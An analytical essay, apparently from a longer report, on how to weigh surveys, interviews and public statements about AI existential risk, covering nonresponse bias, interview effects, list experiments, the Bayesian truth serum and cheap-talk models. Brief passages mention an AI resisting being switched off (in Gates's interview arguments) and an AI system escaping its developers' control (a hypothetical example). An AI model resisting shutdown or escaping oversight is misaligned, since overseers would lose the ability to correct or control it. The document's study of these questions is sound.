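AI Impacts' December 2024 survey has a much better defined sample than either set of interviews. Researchers gave a median chance of 10% and a mean of 18.3% that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe human disempowerment. AI Impacts worded the question in three slightly different ways and put each version to a random part of the sample. According to Portfolio, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any version gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

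The answers behind these averages vary widely. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reanalyzed the 2023 survey data and found that the middle 90% of answers to the general question ran from 0% to 70%. With answers this scattered, a change in who replies can easily change the result.

The median had been 5% in 2023, so it doubled in about a year. But many people answer such questions with round numbers, and the median can jump from 5% to 10% once just over half the sample gives at least 10%. According to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart, between 38% and 51% of respondents had already done so in 2023, depending on the wording. The response rate also fell from 15% to 10% between the two surveys. Researchers may well have become more worried, but a change in who replied could have produced some of the rise.

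### The critics

Most objections to these surveys date from the 2023 round. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quoted several researchers who thought the survey leaned towards alarm. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He said many of them were written from the perspective of people who expect doom, and some required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform humans at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part but later regretted it, because the survey's questions about extinction didn't specify how it would happen.

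Dietterich's refusal shows how non-response bias can arise. If many people who think the risk is exaggerated refuse for his reason, the remaining answers will be too high. But his objection to the assumption about machines applies to only some of the survey. The general extinction question is about "future AI advances", so respondents can answer it even if they think such machines will never exist.

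Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited to take the AI Impacts survey but didn't respond, because she generally ignores emails from strangers asking her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people, who get less email, and people keen to make their voices heard. Only the second group is an obvious threat to the result, since junior researchers may be more or less worried than senior ones. Mitchell also objected that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences. That is a fault in the sampling frame, so sending more reminders to the people on the list wouldn't correct it.

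Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funders, which have included Open Philanthropy and others associated with effective altruism. Some of these funders have also paid for campaigns on AI's existential risks. Grace told Scientific American that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assumed, and that she had written one of the best pieces against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct. None of the critics quoted in the article measured how much the sample or the funding had changed the answers, so the word "exaggerates" in its headline is stronger than their evidence supports.

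### Grace's defence

Grace is defending her own work, so she has a stake in how its quality is judged. But most of her reply gives facts about how she ran the survey, and the 2023 data are public, so a critic can recalculate her figures.

She says that AI Impacts tried to keep people's opinions about extinction from affecting whether they answered. The 2023 invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress". The Harvard audience that Kestin and Soares polled, by contrast, knew the subject before they came. AI Impacts also sent reminders and paid respondents $50, which gives people who don't care about the subject a reason to answer. The payment may attract students more than well-paid company staff, but it should make the decision to answer depend less on an interest in extinction.

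Some people could still have recognised Grace's name or her organisation. In 2022 she sent invitations with different combinations of affiliations and logos, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in how many people replied. She admits this wasn't a careful experiment. The invitation also included links to earlier rounds of the survey, though Grace says the linked pages didn't feature extinction prominently.

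In 2023, 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end of the survey. Around 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and Dietterich may have been one of them. Even if everyone in that group put the risk below 10%, counting them would lower the share who put it at 10% or more only from 38–51% to 32–43%. In the 2024 survey, the sample included 91 people who answered no version of the extinction question. If all of them had answered below 10%, the published 51% would have fallen to 48%.

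Grace accepts that people who work on AI safety were probably more likely to respond, and some of them wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of the 2023 respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people, and she treats this as a rough upper limit on the share of safety researchers in the sample. If the share was the same in 2024, and all of these people were among the 51%, removing them would lower that figure to 45%.

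Her best evidence comes from respondents at the other end of that scale. In 2023, the median estimate among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" was also 5%. These people are unlikely to have answered the survey in order to warn the world about superhuman machines, so it is hard to argue that campaigners produced the 2023 median. The comparison is weaker support for the 2024 result, which comes from a different sample. It also gives little reason to think the estimates are accurate, because people who have barely considered a question may choose 5% just to mean "unlikely but possible".

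The 2024 answers contain another sign that campaigners trying to stop AI didn't dominate the sample. AI Impacts asked respondents which pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 34% chose a faster pace than the current one, 29% the current pace, and 34% a slower one. Only 9% chose a much slower pace.

Some people declined because of their opinions. In 2024, AI Impacts gave people who declined a link to explain why, and 2 of the 12 who used it mentioned consequences they expected from such research, including support for slowing AI down. Grace thinks it possible, though unlikely, that about 10% of non-respondents had such reasons. If all of them would have answered below 10%, and the other non-respondents resembled the people who replied, the true share answering 10% or more would be 46% instead of 51%.

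Grace also says that there was little incentive to please funders, because money for this kind of work had been easy to find. This answers the suspicion that she needed particular results to keep the survey going. But the money may have been easy to find because the funders were already interested in extinction, and that interest could affect which questions a survey asks even if nobody tampered with the sample.

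### The widest possible error

None of these checks shows what the other 90% of the invited researchers think, but one can calculate how far off the published figure could be without assuming anything about them.

Let r be the response rate and s the share of respondents who hold an opinion, in this case that the risk is at least 10%. Let u be the unknown share of non-respondents who hold it. The true share among everyone invited is

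rs + (1 − r)u

If no non-respondent holds the opinion, u is 0 and the true share is rs. If they all hold it, u is 1 and the true share is rs + 1 − r. With a response rate of 10% and an observed share of 51%, these limits are

0.10 × 0.51 = 0.051

0.051 + 1 − 0.10 = 0.951

So the true share lies somewhere between about 5% and 95%. The usual margin of error for 1,489 people is much smaller, about 2.5 percentage points either way, but it covers only chance in sampling and assumes that the people who replied are like those who didn't.

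The distance between the two limits is 1 − r, whatever the size of the survey. If AI Impacts had invited ten times as many people and a tenth of them had answered, the limits would be just as far apart. A gap of 20 points would require replies from 80% of the people invited. When fewer than half reply, the missing answers could put the median at any value.

The calculation shows just as much uncertainty in surveys that sceptics like to cite. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 3% of the respondents who said what worried them most named existential risk. The response rate was 4%, so the true share could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%.

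The true share is very unlikely to be near either limit. In the AI Impacts survey, it could be as low as 5% only if every researcher who put the risk at 10% or more had replied, which is implausible for people with busy jobs. The limits show how much the conclusion depends on an assumption about the people who didn't reply, and a more useful calculation would make that assumption explicit.

### If worried people answer more often

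Call people worried if they put the risk at 10% or more, and suppose that they are k times as likely to answer as everyone else. If t is the true share of worried people, they make up this share of the respondents:

s = kt / (kt + 1 − t)

Solving for t gives

t = s / (s + k(1 − s))

The formula divides the observed odds by k. The survey found about 51 worried people for every 49 others. If worried people were twice as likely to reply, the correct odds would be 25.5 to 49, and the true share would be 34%. The following table also shows how often each group must have replied to produce an overall response rate of 10%.

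| Worried people's likelihood of answering, compared with others (k) | True share worried | Worried people who replied | Others who replied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% | 8% | 15% |
| Equally likely | 51% | 10% | 10% |
| Twice as likely | 34% | 15% | 7% |
| Three times as likely | 26% | 20% | 7% |
| 9.4 times as likely | 10% | 51% | 5% |

The true share falls below 10% only if k is greater than about 9.4. In that case, half of the worried researchers would have replied to an email that didn't mention extinction, compared with about one in twenty of the others. A gap that large is very hard to believe, given the vague invitation and the $50 payment.

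The claim that most AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more is far less secure. If worried people were only 5% more likely to reply, the true share would be slightly below half. Newspapers that reported "half of AI researchers" were describing only those who replied. We can conclude only that a substantial minority of the researchers on the list, and possibly a majority, put the risk that high.

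We don't know the real value of k, but AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents in 2023 on characteristics it could look up. Women were about 66% as likely to take part as the average person invited, and people who had been undergraduates in Asia were about 84% as likely. The second group gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate would have made the overall figure slightly too low. These differences are much smaller than ninefold, or even twofold. But fear of extinction might affect people's willingness to answer more than their sex or education does, and researchers can't look up a non-respondent's fears.

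A survey team could estimate k by picking a few hundred non-respondents at random and trying much harder to reach them, with a larger payment and a single question that takes a minute. If 48% of these people put the risk at 10% or more, the original result would look sound. If only 20% did, k would be well above 1. Grace has suggested a similar test that would pay some respondents much more than $50.

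The formula also works for groups that may be reluctant to answer. If researchers whose greatest worry was existential risk were only a third as likely as others to reply to O'Donovan and colleagues, their true share would be 8.5% instead of 3%. There is no particular reason to think they were, but anyone who applies large corrections to surveys should be ready to do so whether or not they like the results.

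Chatbots rarely decline to answer, so polling them largely avoids the problem of nonresponse. Kauk put the general extinction question to 241 language models, and 97% of the requests produced a usable reply. The median was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among the researchers in 2023. But 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the answers probably echo what people have already published. Treating the models' 10% as independent support for the researchers' 10% may therefore count some of the same respondents twice.

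## How the interview itself changes what people say

Even if everyone invited to a study took part, their answers would still depend on who was asking and who might hear. One respondent to Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's survey of AI safety researchers later described this on an online forum. In two conversations with people likely to be put off by high figures, the respondent had given unusually low chances of transformative AI (AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did) arriving within ten years, and noticed this only afterwards. In the anonymous survey, the same person felt odd giving 65% to things that respected colleagues would probably put at 10%, but answered honestly anyway.

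### Reasons to go higher or lower

A speaker who wants a government to act has a reason to give a high figure, and one who wants to keep a job or avoid a panic has a reason to give a low one. Neither has to lie, since an engineer who thinks the chance of a catastrophe is between 5% and 30% can tell a minister 30% and an investor 5%, and defend both figures. Asking for the whole range leaves speakers much less room to choose a figure that suits the listener. When Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, he gave only a lower limit, which would fit a belief of 11% or of 60%.

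Rob Bensinger, who ran the other 2021 survey of safety researchers, suggested several reasons why people might state low figures in public. Calling a risk unlikely but worrying sounds more like sober science than calling it probable, which can make the speaker sound like a crank. A high figure might also start a panic or take hours to defend. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives soften their fears for the press fits this account. But his post, reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), gives no names or figures, so readers can't tell from it how much executives soften them. A researcher could measure this by asking the same executives the same question twice, once for publication and once in confidence.

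Another participant in the forum discussion pointed out that Bensinger's explanation doesn't fit three earlier anonymous surveys, which had all produced lower figures than his. If people lower their figures only in public, anonymous surveys should produce higher ones. Bensinger's respondents also knew that he worked at MIRI and thought the risk was high, so some of them may have raised their answers to please him. Because he surveyed all of them himself, we can't tell from the results how much difference this made.

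The pressure can also change within days. Zeteo collected statements from nine people, including Coxon, who had warned about AI within 72 hours, and asked what had taken them so long. Some may have waited for somebody else to take the risk of speaking first, and others may have found it easier to agree with a post that millions of people had already seen. An interviewer who spoke to the same employee on 7 September and 10 September might have heard two different answers even if the employee's beliefs had not changed, so a study should give the date of each interview.

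### Names, approval and the right to change a quotation

In an anonymous study, researchers keep no record of who gave which answer, while in a confidential one they know but promise not to tell. Severin Field's survey of AI experts was anonymous, and he told participants that he was collecting no personal information. This protected them well, but he couldn't go back and ask a participant what an answer meant. Confidentiality allows such follow-up questions, as long as participants trust the researchers to keep their promise.

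People interviewed under their own names risk their reputation if they exaggerate, but they also risk annoying their employer. Anonymity removes both pressures, so it should help most with people who are hiding a view their employer would dislike, and least with campaigners, who may be happy to shock readers if they don't have to answer for it. A study could let everyone choose whether to be named and report how many chose each option.

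Many company staff need approval before they speak. Anna Wang of Anthropic, one of those who backed Coxon, wrote that she was posting "in personal capacity", although the same post named her present and previous employers. The phrase means that the company had not endorsed her words, but she could still suffer for them at work. An interview approved by a press office shows what the company is willing to let people say, so readers can't treat a lack of alarming remarks as evidence that the interviewee isn't alarmed.

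Interviewees often ask to check their quotations before publication. This catches mistakes, and people may speak more freely if they know they can withdraw a careless sentence later. But they can also replace what they believe with something safer. The researchers could agree to correct errors and remove identifying details, but publish a count of the passages that interviewees softened or deleted. It would be useful to report, for example, that eight of 20 people toned down their remarks about their employer.

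An interviewer's known opinions can also affect the answers, and this is hard to prevent because experts can easily look those opinions up. A sceptic may give a lower risk estimate than usual to push back against an interviewer known for campaigning on AI risk, while a polite interviewee may give a higher one to be agreeable. One remedy is to use two interviewers with opposite public views and assign them to interviewees at random. If one of them consistently hears higher estimates, the difference comes from the interviewer.

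### Vael Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates picked 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading machine-learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. This was a much broader group than Euan McLean's 17 safety experts. But during the interviews, Gates also presented arguments for worrying about advanced AI, then discussed them with the researchers.

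Before asking when very capable AI would arrive, Gates gave a short speech on ten years of rapid progress and invited the listener to imagine the trend continuing. At some point in the conversation, 73 of the 97 interviewees said such AI would come. Gates then argued that highly intelligent systems would fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this was dangerous. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anybody, and also argued that such a system would have an incentive to prevent people from switching it off.

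Of the 95 people who responded to the argument about designers' intentions, 55 called it valid at some point and 58 called it invalid at some point, so at least 18 said both. The published analysis counted anyone who had ever said "valid" as accepting the argument, which gives 58% acceptance. If it had instead counted anyone who had ever said "invalid" as rejecting the argument, acceptance would have been no more than 39%. People try out opinions in a long conversation, so the measured level of agreement can depend heavily on which of their statements analysts count.

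Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work. The high response rate makes it unlikely that only the most impressed people answered. But the yes-or-no questions came from the person who had interviewed them, and some may have said yes out of politeness.

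A lasting effect doesn't necessarily mean greater worry. Among those who had called the argument about designers' intentions valid, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. Some of the others may have been persuaded later, and some may have come away with better reasons for their doubts. The follow-up had no question about which way people had moved. But many interviewees thought the conversation had changed them, so what they said near the end is a poor guide to what AI researchers believed before anyone argued with them.

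Gates also adjusted the questions to the person. Of the 58 people with a recorded answer, 24 (41%) said they had changed their minds during the interview. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds, particularly if they were frustrated, which left sceptical answers out of the count. If none of the 39 people without a recorded answer had changed their minds, the share would be 25%.

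Of the 97 interviewees, 83 agreed to share anonymised transcripts. Eleven had agreed before the interview, and most of the others decided months afterwards, when they knew what they had said. Asking afterwards is a good way to obtain consent, but the shared transcripts exclude the 14 people who refused or never replied.

An interviewer who wants to discuss arguments can still measure opinion by asking for an estimate before presenting any arguments and again at the end. Kestin and Soares did this at their Harvard event, where the share of the audience who put the risk at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%. The first figure measures the views people arrived with, and the increase measures the event's effect on those views.

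### What an open question measures

O'Donovan and colleagues asked AI researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. They invited 99,516 people without offering payment. The 7.6% response rate they report counts everyone who started the survey. Counting only usable responses gives 4.3%, which matches the figure Katja Grace cited.

Among the 3,718 answers to the open question, malicious use came first at 10.6%, followed by misuse at 9.9% and misinformation at 8.8%. Existential risk came to 3.4%. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes sorting the answers by hand after automated methods proved unhelpful, and accepts that subjective judgement shaped the categories. The choice of categories affects the result, because alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified worries about safety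 (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk. One answer could fall into as many as three categories, so the share who raised at least one of these five subjects lies between 4% and 12%, which is a small minority even at the upper end, though 12% would be several times the 3.4% recorded for existential risk alone.

The same researchers gave very different answers when they could tick worries on a list. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 77% ticked misinformation and fake news, almost nine times the share who had named it unprompted. The two figures don't conflict, because respondents could tick several worries on the list but had to name a single greatest worry in the open question. An open question measures what comes to mind first, which depends on the news, the respondent's own work and what seems urgent, as well as how likely or harmful each risk is.

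A closed question about probability brings up a subject the respondent might not have mentioned and asks for a number. Suppose 100 researchers all think there is a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction and a 90% chance that it will flood elections with lies. If they worry most about whatever is most likely, all 100 will answer "misinformation" to an open question about their biggest worry. A closed question about the probability of extinction would produce a median of 10%. Both results would be correct, and a newspaper could use either to claim that experts are worried or that they aren't.

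O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking researchers for probabilities treats them as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. The objection has some force, because a person who has never thought about extinction will still give a number. But the answers to O'Donovan and colleagues' own question also depended on what people expected of the future. Of those who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't.

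The answer options can also influence people. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett gave respondents a list of percentages with 14 choices below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger asked for a number. Bensinger argued that the list made low answers look normal. This and the difference in wording could explain part of the gap between the two surveys' medians. A researcher who wants both spontaneous and prompted answers should ask the open question first, since nobody can answer it spontaneously after reading a page about extinction.

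### Questions that are harder to prepare for

People who speak about AI risk for a living have answered "How worried are you?" many times, so an interviewer will learn more from questions they can't answer by repeating a position. The following four questions work equally well with a safety campaigner and with an executive who calls the danger imaginary.

| What to ask for | Sample question | Sign of a weak answer |
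|---|---|---|
| The best evidence against the speaker's view | "What is the strongest evidence that you're wrong about this, and who argues it best?" | A version of the argument that its supporters wouldn't recognise |
| Near-term predictions | "What will AI systems do by the end of next year that your critics don't expect, and how sure are you?" | Something that both sides already expect |
| Colleagues' beliefs | "If the ten people you work with most answered in secret, how many would put the risk above 10%?" | "Everyone here agrees" |
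| What would change the speaker's mind | "What result in the next two years would halve your estimate, and what would double it?" | Only evidence that nobody could obtain |

The question about opposing evidence shows whether someone understands the other side, though a skilled debater can answer it well without being open to persuasion. The question about changing one's mind is more demanding, because the speaker commits to a test in advance. For example, an interviewer could ask Yann LeCun what an incident report would have to contain to persuade him that bad test environments weren't to blame for the summer's break-ins.

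Vague statements become more useful when the interviewer asks for details. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) reported Hubinger's written statement that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. An interviewer could ask what such a plan would contain, which parts are missing, and what the company should have finished by next summer if it were on track.

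People can often describe their colleagues' views more freely than their own. Wang wrote that Coxon's fear was "a common sentiment amongst my peers". An interviewer would naturally ask how many peers she means and how she knows. Her answer will be biased towards her friends' views. It may also be evidence of her own opinion, since people tend to assume others think as they do.

### List experiments

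A list experiment lets people admit to something without the researcher learning who admitted it. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group reads four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed a paper this month", and reports only how many are true. The other group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one, such as "I have told a journalist that the risk is lower than I think it is". If the first group averages 2.1 true statements and the second 2.4, about 30% of respondents have understated the risk to a journalist.

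A list experiment needs a lot of people because the harmless statements add noise. If the counts within each group typically vary by about one, the margin of error on that 30% is about 28 percentage points with 100 people in each group, and about 9 points with 1,000. A direct question to 200 people would have a margin of about 6 points, but some of them would lie. The protection also fails for anyone who would answer "five", since that answer reveals that all the statements are true of them. An interview study of 20 people is too small for a list experiment, but a survey the size of O'Donovan and colleagues' could use one.

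### The Bayesian truth serum

Dražen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, gives high scores to answers that are more common than respondents collectively predicted. Each person answers a multiple-choice question and also predicts what share of the others will choose each answer. In the form used by Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, a person who chooses answer k scores

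ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

Here x̄ₖ is the share of people who chose answer k, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share (the nth root of the product of the n predictions). The person's own prediction for answer j is yⱼ, and the sum runs over all the answers. The part before the plus sign, the information score, is positive when the chosen answer is more common than people predicted. The rest is the prediction score, which is zero for a perfect prediction and negative for any other.

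Suppose 100 researchers say whether they put the risk of an existential catastrophe at 10% or more, and predict what percentage of the group will say yes. Forty say yes, and each predicts 35%. Sixty say no, and each predicts 20%.

| | People who said yes | People who said no |
|---|---|---|
| Actual share | 40% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of predictions for that answer | 25% | 74% |
| Information score | +0.47 | −0.20 |
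| Prediction score | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Total | +0.46 | −0.31 |

"Yes" scores higher because it was more common than people predicted. Someone who believes "no" still has reason to say so, because she has to answer before seeing the results. She expects 20% to say yes. If she also realises that the worried people will predict 35%, she can calculate that the geometric mean of the predictions will be about 22.4%. She would then expect "yes" to be rarer than predicted and to score ln(0.20 / 0.224), or −0.11, while "no" would score +0.04. The worried researchers expect the reverse. Each side expects to score best by telling the truth, because people treat their own opinion as a sign that others share it.

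There is some evidence that the method works in practice. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of ways to make survey answers more truthful, cites a test by Weaver and Prelec in which the method did better than asking people to swear a solemn oath.

This scoring method works badly in small groups, where one person's answer noticeably changes the result. Suppose the woman who believes "no" is one of only ten respondents, with the same predictions as before, and two of the other nine say yes. If she says no, eight of the ten have said no, and her information score is ln(0.80 / 0.767), or 0.04. If she lies, three of the ten have said yes, which makes "yes" more common than predicted, and her information score is ln(0.30 / 0.224), or 0.29. Her prediction score falls by only 0.03, so lying raises her total. Mytsyk and colleagues cite later versions that work with small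 groups, one by Witkowski and Parkes for yes-or-no questions and one by Radanovic and Faltings for questions with more answers.

Even for large groups, the proof assumes that respondents start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and differ only because of what each has privately learned, according to *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (2016). Safety researchers and their critics may well start from different beliefs. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) adds that the method suits only questions with fixed categories, so a researcher would have to sort percentages into bands. It also notes that respondents can settle on dishonest patterns of answering that are rewarded at least as well as honesty.

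The reward also has to outweigh the respondent's other interests. A $50 prize for the highest score might make a graduate student answer more carefully, but it would have little effect on an executive whose shares could lose millions, or a campaigner who hopes the result will persuade a parliament. It also wouldn't correct motivated judgement, because someone whose job has sincerely convinced them that the risk is 1%, or 50%, expects to score best by giving that number.

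## How much weight an interested statement deserves

Even when an interviewer words the questions carefully, the answers come from people with something to gain or lose, so a reader has to decide how far to believe them. The likelihood ratio can help. It is the probability that a witness would make a statement if a claim were true, divided by the probability that they would make it if the claim were false. A ratio of 1 means the witness was equally likely to make the statement either way, so the reader has learned nothing about the claim. The further the ratio is from 1, the more the reader should change their mind.

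The calculation uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A 20% chance corresponds to odds of 0.20 / 0.80, or 0.25. The reader multiplies these odds by the likelihood ratio to get new odds, then divides the new odds by one plus the new odds to get a probability.

### Three invented statements

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI system is dangerous, meaning that it would escape its developers' control after release. A campaigner whose salary depends on donors' fears then calls it dangerous. The reader thinks the probability that she would say this is 0.95 if the system were dangerous and 0.80 if it were not. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds from 0.25 to 0.30 and the probability from 20% to only about 23%.

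Next, an engineer at the company that built the system gives the same warning, knowing that it will probably end her career there. The probability that she would warn is only 0.40 if the system is dangerous, because most people in her position keep quiet, and 0.05 if it is safe. The ratio is 8, so the odds that the system is dangerous rise to 2, and the probability rises to about 67%. Her warning is strong evidence, even though she would usually have said nothing, because she would have been much less likely to give it about a safe system.

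Suppose the campaigner had instead called the system safe. She would do that with a probability of 0.05 if it were dangerous and 0.20 if it were safe, a ratio of 0.25. The reader's probability that the system is dangerous would fall from 20% to about 6%.

In general, a statement deserves less weight if the speaker's stake would lead a listener to expect it, and more if it wouldn't. When a campaigner is paid to warn about AI risk, her warnings are almost worthless as evidence, but her reassurance is strong evidence. A listener who ignores everybody with a stake will therefore miss the statements that people make against their own interest, which are some of the best evidence available.

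### Reassurance from companies and concessions from sceptics

The same calculation applies to people who gain by reassuring the public. In the table below, a company spokesman is as eager to reassure as the campaigner is to warn.

| Witness | Statement | Probability if dangerous | Probability if safe | Likelihood ratio | New probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigner | "Dangerous" | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 23% |
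| Campaigner | "Safe" | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 6% |
| Spokesman | "Safe" | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 17% |
| Spokesman | "Dangerous" | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4 | 50% |

Jensen Huang of Nvidia called fears of extinction "made up". One would expect roughly that from the head of a company that sells AI chips, so it should hardly lower anyone's estimate of the risk. A sceptic who concedes a danger deserves more attention, provided he would rarely make the concession if the danger were imaginary. Andrew Ng's remark that controlling AI systems needs "important engineering work" doesn't meet this test, because an engineer could say the same of any powerful machine while thinking, as Ng does, that talk of extinction is ridiculous.

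Statements by the same speaker can deserve very different weight, even when they are only a few sentences apart. According to NDTV's *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'*, Evan Hubinger wrote that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best", that it had no plan yet to align superintelligence, and that the risk from present models was low. Almost any loyal employee would offer the praise. The reassurance about present models also suits a company that sells them, though it weakens a warning meant to frighten people. The admission about the missing plan is the most informative of the three, because it embarrasses a company that is about to go public. But Hubinger leads the team that would have to produce the plan, and teams with unsolved problems get money and staff, so he had less reason to withhold the admission than a colleague in sales would have had.

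Jacob Coxon made a statement against his own case when he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. Somebody who wanted only to damage the company would have left this out. The statement is good evidence that he was reporting honestly, but weaker evidence about Anthropic's conduct, because he had worked there for only four months and might have seen nothing even if managers had compromised safety in other parts of the company.

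### What giving up shares proves

Resigning can be more convincing than talking because the person gives something up. Economists call an act a signal if people with a certain quality find it worthwhile and people without it don't. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, recalls Michael Spence's example of talented workers who get extra education to show employers their talent. A resignation can show sincerity in the same way only if an insincere person would lose more than they gained by resigning.

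Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement clause, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in equity. The strength of this signal depends on what he expected to lose when he refused, not what he eventually lost. Someone who privately thought the danger from AI was small would have had little reason to take that risk just to be free to criticise the company.

Coxon's timing is also informative. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Anthropic's staff must stay six months before their shares vest, and contrasts Coxon with researchers who left Google after years of work, presumably with their shares. If Coxon had wanted only attention, he could have waited two more months and had some of the shares as well. He told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain "by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". That is a good answer to the theory that his warning was an advertisement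 for Anthropic, but it doesn't exclude other rewards, and he still held shares in OpenAI. No one has published how much he gave up, and Astral Codex Ten says only that it was "likely" millions of dollars.

Later income and status reduce the net cost. An employee who gives up $2 million but expects $500,000 from speeches and a book expects to lose $1.5 million, and one who expects $3 million from them expects to gain $1 million. If such rewards raised the probability that the engineer in the earlier example would warn about a safe system from 0.05 to 0.20, her ratio would fall from 8 to 2, and the reader's estimate would rise only to 33%. Coxon, who had seen what happened to people who left before him, may have had a better idea of these rewards than Kokotajlo did.

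The cost also has to be judged against what the person can afford. After an early conference in Puerto Rico, Elon Musk agreed to give $10 million to AI safety, which Astral Codex Ten presents as a sign that he cared about the subject before he had an AI business. It was some evidence of that, but a billionaire can give away $10 million more easily than an engineer can give up a year's pay. Anthropic's later value, however, is not a reason to dismiss Dario Amodei's departure from OpenAI, because he couldn't have known the company would become so valuable.

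A witness's sacrifice is evidence only of her sincerity, however much she gives up. Suppose the evidence inside a company is ambiguous, so that an engineer has a 0.60 probability of believing a system is dangerous if it is, and 0.30 if it isn't. If her sincerity is beyond doubt, the likelihood ratio is 0.60 / 0.30, or 2, which raises the reader's probability that the system is dangerous from 20% to 33%. Giving up ten times as much money couldn't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about her judgement. The earlier ratio of 8 assumed that the engineer was rarely mistaken as well as sincere. That is plausible for a system she tests every day but much less so for the future of humanity, and both Kokotajlo and Coxon were making claims about the future.

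### When talk costs nothing

Experts who testify about AI risk usually give up nothing by doing so, and nobody can check the figures they name. Economists call this cheap talk. In the standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), a speaker whose interests differ somewhat from the listener's can still convey information, but only roughly.

Suppose an expert knows the true risk, while the listener initially considers every figure from 0% to 100% equally likely. The listener wants to believe the true figure, but the expert wants the listener to believe one 10 points higher. If the listener took exact figures at face value, an expert who knew the risk was 20% would say 30%. The listener would learn to subtract 10 points, the expert would then add 20 instead, and soon the listener could learn nothing from exact figures.

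The expert can still credibly say "low" or "high" if the expert and the listener both take these to mean below or above 30%. The listener then settles on the middle of the band, which is 15% for "low" and 65% for "high". An expert who knows the risk is 29% wants the listener to believe 39%. 15% is closer to that than 65% is, so the expert does best by truthfully saying "low".

Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, gives a formula for the boundaries of these bands. If θₙ is the nth boundary and b is how far the expert wants to push the listener, then

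θₙ₊₁ = 2θₙ − θₙ₋₁ + 4b

where the first boundary is 0 and the last is 1. The following table shows the greatest detail that an expert can credibly give.

| How much higher the expert wants the listener's estimate to be | Bands the expert can distinguish |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 0–4%, 4–16%, 16–36%, 36–64%, 64–100% |
| 10 points | 0–30%, 30–100% |
| 25 points or more | None |

An expert who wants to raise the risk estimate can give more precise information about low figures than about high ones, because nobody suspects them of understating the risk. A sceptic who wants to lower the estimate can give more precise information about high figures.

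AI risk doesn't meet all the conditions of this model. No expert knows the true figure, and listeners disagree about how far each expert wants to push them, or even in which direction, so the band boundaries can't be used to correct a real estimate. But the broader result, that talk is more informative when the speaker and the listener want similar things, probably still applies. Experts and the public presumably all want to survive, so some honest communication is possible even between people who disagree about regulation. Wolitzky explains that cheap talk conveys nothing if the speaker always wants the same one of two decisions. That would apply to a campaigner who would demand a ban whatever the evidence showed.

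Interested people can sometimes give better information about how things compare than about how large they are. Wolitzky describes an example by Chakraborty and Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and doesn't mind which one the customer buys. The seller exaggerates the value of everything, so praise is useless, but has no reason to lie about which good is better. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from one half to two-thirds and leaves the customer better off. An interviewer could ask a campaigner whether loss of control or engineered disease is the greater danger, instead of how great the danger is overall. The answer would be less reliable if the campaigner's funder cared about only one of them. Wolitzky has a similar doubt about the theory, because even a slight private preference between the goods could determine what the seller says.

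Experts also face consequences if they are caught lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* treats cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, as one extreme and evidence that nobody can fake as the other. Public forecasts about AI fall somewhere between the two. An expert can invent a figure, but may have to explain to colleagues why it differs from last year's.

### Evidence that people can hide but not fake

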